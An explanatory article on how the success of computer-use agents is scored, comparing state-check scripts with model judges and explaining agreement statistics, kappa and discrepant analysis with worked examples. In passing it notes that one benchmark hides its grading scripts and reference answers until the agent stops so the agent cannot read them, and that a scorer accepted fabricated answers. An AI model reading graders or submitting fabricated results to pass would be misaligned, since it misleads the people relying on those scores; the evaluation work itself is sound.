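# Testing automated success metrics for computer-use agents by comparing two judges

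## How the success of computer-use agents is scored automatically

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating ordinary software. It receives screenshots and responds with mouse clicks, keystrokes and sometimes terminal commands. A user might ask it to fill in a spreadsheet, find a rental car or switch off notifications. To measure how often an agent succeeds, developers run it on hundreds of tasks and usually use a program, called the success metric, to mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. The published success rate is the share of attempts marked as passes.

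The program is usually either a state check or a model judge. A state check is a script that inspects what the agent left behind on the computer: files, databases, application settings, the content of a web page, or the agent's answer. A model judge is a language model, often a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, which reads the task and a record of the attempt and returns a verdict. Both make mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the material, which is long, visually rich and ambiguous, so that even human marking is slow and expensive. One way to look for mistakes is to cross-check, scoring the same attempts with two judges and studying those on which they disagree. How to interpret a disagreement depends on how each judge reached its verdict.

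### What an agent leaves behind

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 369 tasks that run on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine, and it became a popular benchmark. At each step the agent gets a screenshot of the desktop, sometimes with an accessibility tree (a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen), and replies with a line of Python code, such as a click at given coordinates. The run ends when the agent issues DONE for a finished task or FAIL for an impossible one, or when it reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 experiments.

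One attempt by an agent at one task is a run, and the record of a run is its trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a study of agents that work in a web browser, write the trajectory as a sequence

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

where each o is an observation of the screen, each a is an action, and each r is the reasoning that the agent gave for the action. The last item, oₙ, is the screen as the agent left it. Many judges rely heavily on that one image.

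In April 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the OSWorld tasks, compared with about 72% for students who had not used the software before. By August 2026 the top entry had reached 90.2% on a revised version of the tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). When an agent fails only one task in ten, a few scoring errors can account for a good part of its recorded failures.

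### From starting state to verdict

A copy of the revised tasks on the data-sharing site Hugging Face includes each task's full configuration. One task asks for a pivot table, a summary that a spreadsheet program computes from raw rows. The table must be in a new sheet named Sheet2 and count how often each invoice number occurs.

The harness (the program that runs the benchmark) starts a virtual machine from a saved snapshot, downloads a workbook named Invoices.xlsx into the user's home folder and opens it in LibreOffice Calc. Every agent therefore begins from the same screen. In a successful run, the agent might select the data, open the pivot table dialog, drag the invoice number into the row field, set the data field to a count, send the result to Sheet2 and issue DONE.

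Before scoring a run, the harness brings the Calc window to the front, waits half a second, presses Ctrl+S to save the workbook and waits another half second. It then runs two kinds of function, which the OSWorld documentation calls getters and metrics. One getter copies Invoices.xlsx out of the virtual machine, and another downloads the gold file, a reference workbook containing a correct solution. The metric function for this task, compare_table, checks only whether the pivot table on Sheet2 has the same row fields, column fields, filters and data fields as the pivot table in the gold file. If it does, the run passes.

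For other tasks, Xie and colleagues describe getters that read Chrome's stored cookies, fetch files from cloud services or pull the accessibility tree of an open email window. They wrote 134 evaluation functions in all and spent about two hours per task writing and testing the evaluation. Much of that effort goes into foreseeing the ways an agent might legitimately succeed. If a task asks for a document as a PDF without naming a folder, the evaluation accepts the file in any of four places. In another task, the agent must identify photographs of mountains and rename the files. The evaluation accepts 44 names for the picture of Everest, including Sagarmatha, Qomolangma and even "Himalayas", the name of the whole range.

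Thirty of the original tasks are impossible by design, typically because the user asks for a feature that the application lacks. For these tasks, the script does not inspect the machine. It passes the run if the agent declares the task infeasible, whatever the agent's reason.

Some benchmarks award partial credit. *OpenComputer* (2026) defines the reward for a run as the number of checks passed divided by the total number of checks. The long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, have about 27 weighted checkpoints each. On Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, a task counts as complete only when every checkpoint passes. The choice of pass threshold can therefore change a success rate even when the agent's actions stay the same.

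### The same run before a model judge

Model judges came into use because each new task needs a new script, or at least new parameters and a new gold file, whereas a model judge needs only the instruction and the trajectory. *CUARewardBench* (2025) traces the move from OSWorld's hand-written scripts to vision-language models, which developers now use to select successful runs as training data and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

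To score the invoice run, a basic judge of the kind Lù and colleagues built would prompt a model with the instruction, the agent's actions and the reasoning for each, and the final state of the screen, as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree. The model writes out its reasoning, then answers three questions in the prompt: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. The answer to the first question is the verdict.

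Automatic judges differ mainly in the evidence they receive. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes a judge that receives the task description and a sequence of screenshots from the run. NNetNav, which Lù and colleagues tested, uses one model to summarise what changed from page to page and a second to rate the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass.

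On the invoice run, the final screenshot would show a column of invoice numbers beside a column of counts, and the action list would fit the instruction. Both judges would most likely pass it. Small changes to the run pull them apart:

- Suppose the agent had counted the invoices some other way and typed the totals into Sheet2. The screen could look much the same, and a judge with only the last screenshot might well pass the run. The state check would fail it, because the workbook contains no pivot table.
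- Suppose instead that the agent built the table properly and then deleted some invoice rows from the original sheet by mistake. The state check would still pass the run, since its one rule concerns Sheet2. The deletion would be in the action list, where a model judge could catch it.
- Suppose the agent never saved the file. The harness saves it before the check, so the state check passes the run. The agent's last screenshot comes from before that save, and a strict model judge could reasonably call the task unfinished.

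In the last case, both judges may have worked as designed. They scored the computer's state at different moments, and the instruction does not mention saving.

A state check can examine things that never appear on the screen, such as cells outside the visible window or a line in a configuration file. It cannot examine the steps the agent took, and it tests only what its author thought to test. The OSWorld setup tutorial includes the code of one metric function, for a task about removing highlighted words. The function compares the document with the gold file and then looks for one background colour, pure yellow. Leftover green highlighting would pass if the document otherwise matched the gold file.

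A model judge can assess the whole run against the wording of the instruction, including results that no script author foresaw, but it can use only the evidence in the run's record. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a case in which that evidence was not enough. The task was to silence notifications on an Ubuntu system, and the screenshots did not show whether the run had succeeded. A basic model judge, which sees only the record, would have had to guess. The judge in that study could operate the computer itself, so it opened the desktop, ran shell commands to read the system settings and established that the run had failed. This kind of judge shares the main advantage of a state check, which is that it can inspect the system directly.

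### Counting the errors

A false pass is a run that the metric scores as a success even though the agent did not complete the task. A false fail is a run scored as a failure even though the agent did complete it. Precision and recall summarise how common these errors are. Precision is the share of the metric's passes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the metric passes.

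Take 100 invented runs, of which 40 really succeeded, and two metrics with different habits:

| | Passes given | Real successes among them | False passes | False fails | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 30 | 27 | 3 | 13 | 90% | 67.5% |
| Model judge | 50 | 36 | 14 | 4 | 72% | 90% |

The state check would report a success rate of 30% and the model judge 50%, while the true rate is 40%. Even a metric that reports the correct rate can give wrong verdicts. Eight false passes and eight false fails would cancel out, so the metric would report exactly 40% and be wrong about 16 runs.

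The invented numbers follow the pattern that Lù and colleagues found in April 2025, when they compared judges with the verdicts of human experts on web tasks. The benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. A judge based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1% when it read the final accessibility tree. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in July 2026 *OSReward* found that even the strongest vision-language judges it tested still tended to mark failed runs as successes.

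Both ratios require knowing which runs really succeeded, which a pair of automated judges does not provide. Comparing the judges' verdicts gives a rate of agreement, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects that rate for chance. It also gives a list of the runs on which they disagree. If the task has a single right verdict, at least one judge must be wrong on each of those runs.

### Repeatable and still wrong

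The usual argument for state checks is that they are repeatable, meaning that the same script returns the same verdict each time it runs on the same final state. Validity is a separate property: the extent to which a metric's verdicts match whether the user got what they asked for.

When the research institute Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld's tasks, it found scoring scripts that were too lenient and others that were too strict. In one task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet opens at 260%, and the script tests only that the zoom level has gone down, so an unreadable 10% would pass. In another, a user wants to see cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which the user never mentioned. Both scripts would return the same result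 every time they checked the same state, so repeating the measurement would not expose the error.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a more extreme case from the benchmark ComtradeBench. Its original scorer gave 0.980 to both correct and fabricated answers, because it checked only the form of the output, not whether the values were correct. ComtradeBench was the only one of the nine benchmarks in the audit whose scorer checked form alone, so the defect seems uncommon.

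A model judge that samples its output can return different verdicts on the same run. Developers can reduce this variation by keeping the judge's settings fixed or by taking the majority of several verdicts. But a majority vote doesn't correct a judge that is lenient every time, because its verdicts already agree.

State checks are repeatable only if nothing relevant outside the virtual machine changes, so an agent could do the same competent work in two different months and get different verdicts. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OSWorld tasks depend on live data from the internet. XLANG, the Hong Kong laboratory behind OSWorld, made a major revision to the benchmark in July 2025. The causes of breakage it listed included a car rental site that had introduced a CAPTCHA and websites that had changed their addresses or page structure.

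Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours checking their benchmark in four rounds, and still wrote that further testing could reduce false positives and negatives. A later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), found that successful runs were marked as failures often enough to matter across five benchmarks.

### Which judge to trust

Researchers disagree about how to use the two judges. Some keep the state check as the standard because it reads the actual files and anyone can rerun it, and they want evidence before letting a model overrule it. Others prefer the model judge because a script recognises only the solutions that whoever wrote it foresaw, while a model can read the instruction and accept an unexpected result that satisfies it. A more practical group treats neither judge as final. When the two disagree, an engineer checks the script, the judge's prompt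 and the wording of the task, and fixes whichever is at fault. The most cautious researchers argue that both judges can be wrong about the same run in the same way, so comparing them cannot establish accuracy until people have labelled at least a sample of the runs.

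## How to compare two judges and read the result

All four groups could begin with the same cross-check. Choosing which runs people should then inspect is harder than counting the verdicts, because the obvious choice, inspecting only the disagreements, makes both judges look more accurate than they are.

### Fixing the runs and scoring them blind

Suppose a user asks an agent to export the Orders sheet of a workbook as a CSV file named orders.csv in the Documents folder, leaving the workbook unchanged. A CSV file is plain text, with one line per row and commas between the values. Developers prepare 200 workbooks, and the agent attempts the export once on each. The script compares orders.csv with a gold file line by line and checks nothing else. The model judge gets the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot.

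The developers first store every trajectory with a copy of the final disk, so that both judges and any later reviewer examine the same attempt. If they reran the agent for the second judge, they could not tell whether different verdicts came from the judges or from differences between the attempts. They also freeze the script, the judge model and its prompt.

The choice of runs also affects the result, because a set made up of obvious successes and obvious failures would make a judge look more accurate than it would be in use. Medical laboratories face the same problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. A study that leaves out the difficult, borderline patients will overstate how well the test performs in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives advice on such comparisons.

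Using 200 workbooks is better than making 200 attempts at one workbook, because repeated attempts share the quirks of a single file. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for vets who examine both eyes of each dog. Counting the two eyes as independent cases makes the results look more precise than they are.

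Next, both judges score the runs without seeing each other's verdicts. The human reviewers should start blind as well. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes an April 2026 experiment in which people labelled 106 web runs, first without and then with the verdict and reasoning of a model judge built on GPT-5.2. After seeing the judge's output, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The researchers attribute this to the judge pointing out failures the labellers had missed. That is plausible, but deference to a confident written argument could produce the same numbers. Recording a blind verdict first at least preserves the reviewer's independent judgement.

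Some runs will have no clear verdict, perhaps because the script crashed or the model's output was inconclusive. Dropping these runs can bias the result. One option the FDA offers is to calculate the result twice, counting the unclear cases first as positives and then as negatives.

### The two-by-two table

The 200 pairs of verdicts fall into four cells:

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
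|---|---|---|---|
| Script passes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Script fails | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The script reports a success rate of 50% and the model 60%. They agree on 160 of the 200 runs, or 80%.

Some of that agreement would occur even if the judges gave their verdicts at random. A script that passes half the runs and a model that passes 60% would both pass 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of runs by chance and both fail 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, which makes 50% chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest value that difference could take:

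κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The disagreements are lopsided, with 30 in one cell and 10 in the other. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would turn up only about twice in a thousand comparisons. So the model really does pass more of these runs than the script. The counts cannot show whether the model is too lenient or the script too strict, because either judge can be at fault in either cell:

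| | The script is wrong | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Script passes, model fails | The agent deleted the other sheets, saved the workbook and then exported Orders correctly. The script checks only the CSV file. The model found the deletion in the list of actions. | The agent exported the sheet correctly with a terminal command that printed nothing. The last screenshot shows a nearly empty terminal, and the model treated the lack of visible confirmation as a failure. |
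| Script fails, model passes | The agent's file has quotation marks around the text values and the gold file has none. A spreadsheet program reads both files identically, but the script compares the raw text. | The agent exported the Summary sheet under the name orders.csv. The last screenshot shows a file with the right name in the right folder, and the model could not see its contents. |

Both judges can also be wrong about the same run. Suppose the workbook displays a product code as 00417, but the export writes it as 417. If the developer made the gold file with the same export settings, the script will pass the run, and the model will pass it because the screenshot looks right. The judges can make the same error for unrelated reasons. If an agent exports the sheet from the terminal and puts quotation marks around the text values, both judges could wrongly fail the run, the script because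 the file doesn't match the gold file and the model because the screenshot doesn't show the export.

### Adjudicating the runs

To find out which verdicts are right, reviewers open the CSV file, the workbook and the trajectory. They check all 40 disagreements and a random sample of the agreements (20 of the 90 joint passes and 14 of the 70 joint fails).

Among the 30 runs that only the model passed, the script was wrong on 12. Among the 10 that only the script passed, it was wrong on 6. One of the 20 sampled joint passes was really a failure, and one of the 14 sampled joint fails was really a success. The reviewers then scale each sample up to the size of its cell:

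| Cell | Runs | Reviewed | Real successes found | Estimated real successes in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 20 | 19 | 85.5 |
| Script alone passes | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Model alone passes | 30 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Both fail | 70 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 74 | 36 | 106.5 |

The estimated true success rate is 106.5 / 200, or about 53%. Without the scaling, dividing the 36 successes by the 74 reviewed runs would give 49%, but disagreements are heavily over-represented among those runs.

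The same counts give each judge's errors. The script has an estimated 10.5 false passes and 17 false fails, for a total of 27.5 errors. The model has an estimated 22.5 false passes and 9 false fails, for a total of 31.5. The script makes only slightly fewer errors, but its success rate (50%) is much closer to the true rate (53%) than the model's (60%) because more of its false passes and false fails cancel out.

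All of these figures are uncertain because the estimate of shared errors depends on two runs, one in each sample. The estimated success rate would have been 48.5% if the reviewers had drawn two bad joint passes and no bad joint fails, and 58% if they had drawn no bad joint passes and two bad joint fails. One error in 20 runs is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 24%.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, derived standard errors for this design, an idea they credit to Meier (1998). Applied to the table above, their formulas give a 95% range of roughly 44% to 62% for the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind, which includes both the script's 50% and the model's 60%. For these 200 runs alone, the range narrows to about 47% to 60%. The reviewers have already checked every disagreement, so all the remaining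 uncertainty comes from runs on which the judges agree, and extra reviewing time should go to those.

The design is efficient with larger samples. In an invented example, Hawkins and colleagues take 3,000 specimens and apply a perfect but costly test to 200 from each cell, 800 in all. The new test appeared to detect 90% of real cases when measured against the imperfect reference, but the corrected figure was 95.6%. They would have needed to apply the perfect test to about 1,450 specimens to get the same precision if they had chosen them without regard to the table.

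### What disagreement reveals about error

A simple identity links the table to the judges' error rates:

script's error rate + model's error rate = disagreement rate + 2 × shared-error rate

Each run has one correct verdict, either pass or fail. When the judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the run adds one error to their combined total. When they agree, the run adds no errors if both are right and two if both are wrong. Summing over all runs and dividing by the number of runs shows that the judges' error rates add up to their disagreement rate plus twice the rate at which both are wrong.

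Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same relation in terms of agreement. Two judges agree when both are wrong or neither is. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which they are wrong together, the chance that neither is wrong is 1 − e₁ − e₂ + e₁₂. The last term is there because subtracting both error rates removes the shared errors twice. Adding the chance that both are wrong gives

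agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

In the CSV example, the script's error rate is 13.75% and the model's is 15.75%, which sum to 29.5%. This equals the 20% disagreement rate plus twice the shared error rate of 4.75% (an estimated 9.5 runs).

The two judges' error rates therefore add up to at least their disagreement rate. Since they disagree on 20% of the runs, we know without reviewing any of them that at least one judge has an error rate of 10% or more.

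Agreement between two judges puts no upper limit on their error rates. Two judges that agree on every run could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. More realistically, two judges could disagree on only 2% of runs and both be wrong on another 15%. They would agree on 98% of runs, but their error rates would sum to 32%, which is more than in the CSV example.

The disagreement rate also limits how far apart the two error rates can be, because shared errors add equally to both. If a careful review had found that the script was wrong on 5% of the runs, and the two judges disagreed on 20%, the model's error rate would have to be between 15% and 25%. High agreement is therefore good evidence about a judge's accuracy when the other judge's accuracy is known, but much weaker evidence when the other judge hasn't been validated.

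Without labels, the comparison gives one equation with three unknowns: each judge's error rate and the rate at which both are wrong. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels need more judges and assumptions about how their errors are related. The identity also holds only for two-way verdicts. If judges award partial credit, or choose between a real failure, a scoring error and a broken task, they can disagree and both be wrong. Developers have to convert such verdicts to pass or fail before using the identity.

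### Why checking only the disagreements misleads

Reviewers with limited time may treat a case as settled when both judges agree. Medical laboratories did the same when they evaluated new DNA-amplification tests for infections. They ran the new test and an established one on every specimen, used a third test to settle disagreements, and counted the agreements as correct. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

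In the CSV example, a developer who followed this procedure would find 18 errors by the script and 22 by the model, so the script would appear 91% accurate and the model 89%. Including the sampled agreements lowers these estimates to about 86% and 84%. The success rate would hardly change, at 53.0% instead of 53.25%, but only because the shared false passes and shared false fails almost cancel out. If all 9.5 shared errors had been false passes, the true success rate would have been about 48%, but reviewing the disagreements would still have given 53%.

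The FDA explains that this revision can only raise a test's apparent agreement, because it can turn disagreements into agreements and never rechecks the original agreements. Even if the developer settled the 40 CSV disagreements by tossing a coin, each judge would be marked right on about 20 of them, and its agreement with the "corrected" labels would rise from 80% to about 90%.

A hypothetical study in the FDA's guidance, with 220 patients, shows how large the distortion can be. The new test and the older one agreed on 211 patients, but both were wrong about seven of those, including six who had the condition and tested negative on both. Resolving only the nine disagreements raised the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. In the revised table, the new test appeared to detect 45 of 46 cases (98%), but it had actually detected 44 of 51 (86%).

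Statisticians argued about how much this matters in practice. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* calculated that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is, and that its size depends partly on the proportion of abnormal specimens. Some researchers replied that the bias was small, at least for specificity (the share of healthy patients who test negative), and smaller than the bias from trusting the older test. Hadgu (2001) rejected those conclusions in *Discrepant analysis* and called the method unscientific.

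Hawkins and colleagues took a more qualified position. They wrote that settling the disagreements always raises the estimated sensitivity and specificity, but that the unadjusted figures are biased too, and either set may be closer to the truth. This is a fair defence of discrepant analysis as a rough guess, but a developer who has to choose between the two sets would still need to check some agreements to find out which is closer. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis.

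Reviewing the disagreements is still useful for finding faults, and it can show which judge was right more often. In the CSV example, the script was right on 22 disagreements and the model on 18, so the model made 22 errors and the script made 18. Including the errors they share raises these counts to 31.5 and 27.5, which changes the ratio but leaves the gap at four runs. A split of 22 to 18 is also too close to even to be real evidence that the script is the better judge.

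Some medical researchers now report a third test without using it to change the original results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes retesting specimens on which a new system and a comparison test disagreed. In the 86 disagreements, the third test matched the new system 55 times and the comparison test 31 times. The researchers did not reclassify any results, because the third test could also be wrong and they had run it only on the disagreements.

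The July 2026 audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* checked a sample of the agreements. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed 150 runs that benchmark scripts had marked as failures. People then checked all 74 runs on which the models differed, either in the verdict or in the diagnosis of what went wrong, and 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. The other 46 runs kept the models' shared label. The sample was a real safeguard, but the audit did not use the error rate in those 30 runs to estimate the errors in the 46 unchecked ones, as the CSV example does.

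The audit found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. It included no runs that the scripts had passed, so it covers only the bottom row of the two-by-two table and cannot estimate false passes.

### How kappa moves with the pass rate

Kappa, which researchers often use to summarise how well a judge works, depends on the agent as well as the judge, though readers tend to treat it as a fixed property of the judge. Suppose the two CSV judges made each kind of error on the same share of real successes and real failures as before, but scored a better agent that succeeds on 90% of the tasks. Their agreement would rise from 80% to about 84%, while kappa would fall from 0.60 to about 0.49. Kappa would fall because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when both judges pass most runs. Since the best agents now succeed on about nine in ten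 OSWorld tasks, developers should expect this effect.

The gap between the two measures can be much larger in real data. Kowalska and colleagues studied two vets who examined the structure of dogs' left eyes to decide whether the dogs were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because both approved nearly every dog. When the researchers altered the data to make approvals and refusals about equally common, while keeping the number of disagreements at seven, kappa rose to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes an example with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

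Shankar and Bangdiwala also examine how kappa can be higher for judges whose overall pass rates are further apart. In each of two tables, the raters agree on 60 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.13 when the raters say yes to 60 and 70 cases, and 0.26 when they say yes to 60 and 30. A developer who chose between judges on kappa alone could therefore pick the one whose pass rate differs more from the script's.

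*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* includes a case where two judges agreed more often on one agent's runs than on another's, but kappa was the same. It compares the original GPT-4o judge of WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, with the paper's own judge. On runs by Fara-7B, a small agent, the original judge passed 74.6% and the new one 37.9%. They agreed on 63% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.33. On runs by a stronger agent built on GPT-5, the pass rates were 90.6% and 71.0%. The judges agreed on 78% of those runs, and kappa was again 0.33.

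The researchers treated the new judge as the reference and reported its disagreements with the original as false positives and false negatives. The FDA advises against these terms when the comparison method is not an established standard, and recommends reporting positive and negative percent agreement instead, so that readers don't mistake agreement for accuracy. Those measures also depend on the mix of cases. In the FDA's example, positive agreement fell from 90.9% to 76.8% when the condition became about a third as common, although neither test had changed.

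Statisticians have proposed many replacements for kappa. One of them, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information to that rate. When reference labels are available, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of real successes that a judge passes and the share of real failures that it fails. In the CSV example, that gives about 86% for the script and 84% for the model. These figures would stay the same for a stronger agent if the judges' error rates on successes and on failures did not change, though a better agent may well fail in ways that are harder to spot. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of model judges, leaves kappa out of its main results because its test sets deliberately contained far more of one answer than the other.

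Kappa is still a reasonable way to compare judges on the same set of runs if the four counts are reported with it. A reader can use the counts 90, 10, 30 and 70 to calculate the agreement, both pass rates, the direction of the disagreements and the kappa of 0.6, but can't work out the other figures from kappa alone.

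## The view that state checks should be the standard

Many computer tasks end in a change that the screen does not show. Researchers who want state checks as the standard therefore argue that a judge should read the files, settings and databases directly, and that when a script and a model disagree, the developer should suspect the model first. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls the underlying problem a closed-world limit, meaning that a judge with only the supplied record can't give a reliable verdict when the decisive fact lies outside it.

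### Success that no screenshot shows

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from automated routines for desktop work. One routine types the correct formula into a LibreOffice spreadsheet but closes the window before saving. Another edits an image in GIMP, a free image editor, but never exports the result to the file named in the task. A third adds a Chrome bookmark, but the browser fails to store it. Every frame of these runs looks right, but the benchmark's scripts fail all three. OSWorld's harness performs a save before scoring, but this would not save the spreadsheet because its window is already closed.

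The same researchers had an annotator examine a sample of 19 OSWorld runs that a state-reading judge had rejected, and the annotator confirmed 16 of them as failures. In six of the 16, the error happened inside a script and never appeared on the screen. A second judge, working from the code and the screenshots, had to name the step where each run went wrong. It named the right step, or one close to it, for nine of the ten visible failures and none of the six invisible ones.

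Six in 16 is not a general rate, because these runs came from programs that mix code with clicks. Such programs probably leave less on the screen than an agent that only clicks. On the other hand, the researchers excluded failures caused by a missing software library, which were the most common kind and which the second judge could not detect either.

Other errors appear on the screen but are easy to miss. In an example from *OpenComputer*, the task is to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells, and the agent types "alpha beta" into one. With thin grid lines or a shrunken screenshot, the sheet looks about right, but the workbook file records which cell holds each value. In another example, the terminal prints an error line and the output file does not exist. A screenshot shows only one scroll position of the terminal, so it can miss the error, and it does not show that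 the file is missing.

State checks can go wrong too. The state-reading judge in the 19-run sample gave three false alarms, and in two of them it had read outdated values from saved files. A running application can hold changes it has not yet saved to disk, so whoever writes a check has to know which copy to read.

### Checks for 33 applications

State checks take a lot of work to write when every task needs its own script. OpenComputer, released in May 2026, instead gives each application a set of checks that different tasks can reuse, and an AI agent writes them.

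The agent starts by listing everything about the application that another program can inspect, then picks a reliable way to read each item. Browsers have a debugging protocol that lets a program query their open pages. LibreOffice has a programming interface called UNO. Some applications keep their settings or history in SQLite, a database stored in an ordinary file, and some Linux programs accept queries over D-Bus, a system for passing messages between programs. In other cases the check parses the saved document.

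For each item, the agent writes a small command that either returns the state in a fixed format or compares it with an expected value. It then tests the commands on the live application, using cases that should pass, cases that should fail, missing files and closed programs, and fixes any commands that are unreliable. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks across 33 applications, with an average of 17.7 commands per application and 6.9 checks per task.

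One task uses Zotero, a program for managing references. The agent must create a collection called Papers, a subcollection called Vision inside it, and another called Object Detection inside Vision. Three checks test that the collections exist, and two test that each subcollection is directly inside the right parent. An agent that created all three side by side would pass the first three checks and fail the other two.

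Critics say that a script encodes its author's idea of the solution. But a check on the final state doesn't have to specify how the agent reached it. OpenComputer used the same checks to grade an agent that worked from the command line and agents that clicked through the interface, on 343 tasks that suited both. These checks still depend on their author's idea of an acceptable result, which can be too loose or too narrow. In a task about arranging a piano piece for four instruments, one check requires the score to contain at least 52 notes. Fifty-two wrong notes would meet that requirement, so catching them would take another check that covered the pitches.

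Sometimes the user cares how the agent does the task. Suh and colleagues describe a task that asked for network speeds from a particular web page. The agent took them from a command-line tool instead, and the benchmark's script passed the run because it checked only that the output file named the three measurements. *Claw-Eval* (2026) addresses this weakness by combining a snapshot of the final state with the full record of the run and logs of the requests that outside services received. It also adds its grading scripts and reference answers to the machine only after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read them.

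Scripts can't check some outcomes. In the diagram editor Draw.io, a program can confirm that a connector exists but may not be able to tell whether it visibly joins the right two boxes. OpenComputer excluded 17 generated tasks because they needed this kind of visual judgement. That number understates the problem because the pipeline already favoured tasks whose outcomes a program can inspect. A benchmark built this way may score its own tasks reliably but still be a skewed sample of what people ask agents to do.

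### Scripts and a model against human verdicts

OpenComputer compared the two kinds of judge on 120 completed runs, which human annotators also assessed. The state checks and the model judge used the same checklist. The model first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to hold evidence for each item. It then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

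The state checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs (94%), and the model matched it on 95 (79%). On individual checklist items the two were much closer, at 97.3% and 92.2%. The gap is wider for whole tasks because a single wrong item can reverse the verdict.

If the human verdicts are right, the scripts made 7 errors and the model made 25. If the two judges were never wrong on the same run, they disagreed on 32 runs, and the model was wrong on 25 of those, or 78%. If they were both wrong on some runs, the percentage is higher. Suspecting the model first when the judges disagreed was therefore a good rule for these tasks.

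The comparison favored the scripts, however, partly because the checklist contained only items that code can verify. The scripts read the machine's state while the model worked from the recording, so the result doesn't show how much of the scripts' advantage came from fixed code rather than better access. The scripts had also been repaired because of disagreements with a model. Before the repairs, they agreed with the annotators on 85.2% of the same set, and at that level the model's share of the blame could have been as low as 58%.

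### How lenient model judges are

*OSReward* (July 2026) is a much broader test of model judges. Annotators wrote tasks for websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families attempted them. Three people independently labelled each run after reading the whole record, and two senior reviewers resolved any disagreements. The labelling took about 800 hours and produced 1,019 labelled runs, of which 43% were successes. The researchers then tested 27 models as judges, giving each one the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

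Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%, followed closely by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy doesn't show which way a judge errs, so the researchers also report success recall (the share of real successes passed), which is low when a judge is too strict, and failure recall (the share of real failures caught), which is low when it is too lenient. Opus 4.8 had similar success and failure recall, at 91.1% and 88.9%. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, passed 99.8% of the successes but caught only 46.3% of the failures.

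Across all the judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Part of this imbalance arises because 57% of the runs were failures, so a judge with the same error rate on successes and failures would still wrongly accept about 1.3 runs for every one it wrongly rejected. The rest is leniency, which the researchers trace to judges relying more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots.

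The researchers also built a hard subset of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had split. About 70% of these are failures, and many of their records read like those of completed tasks. The best judge, again Opus 4.8, reached 69.7%, and the average was 52%. A judge that failed every run without looking at it would also score about 70%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, exposes that trick:

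| Judge on the hard subset | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every run | about 70% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
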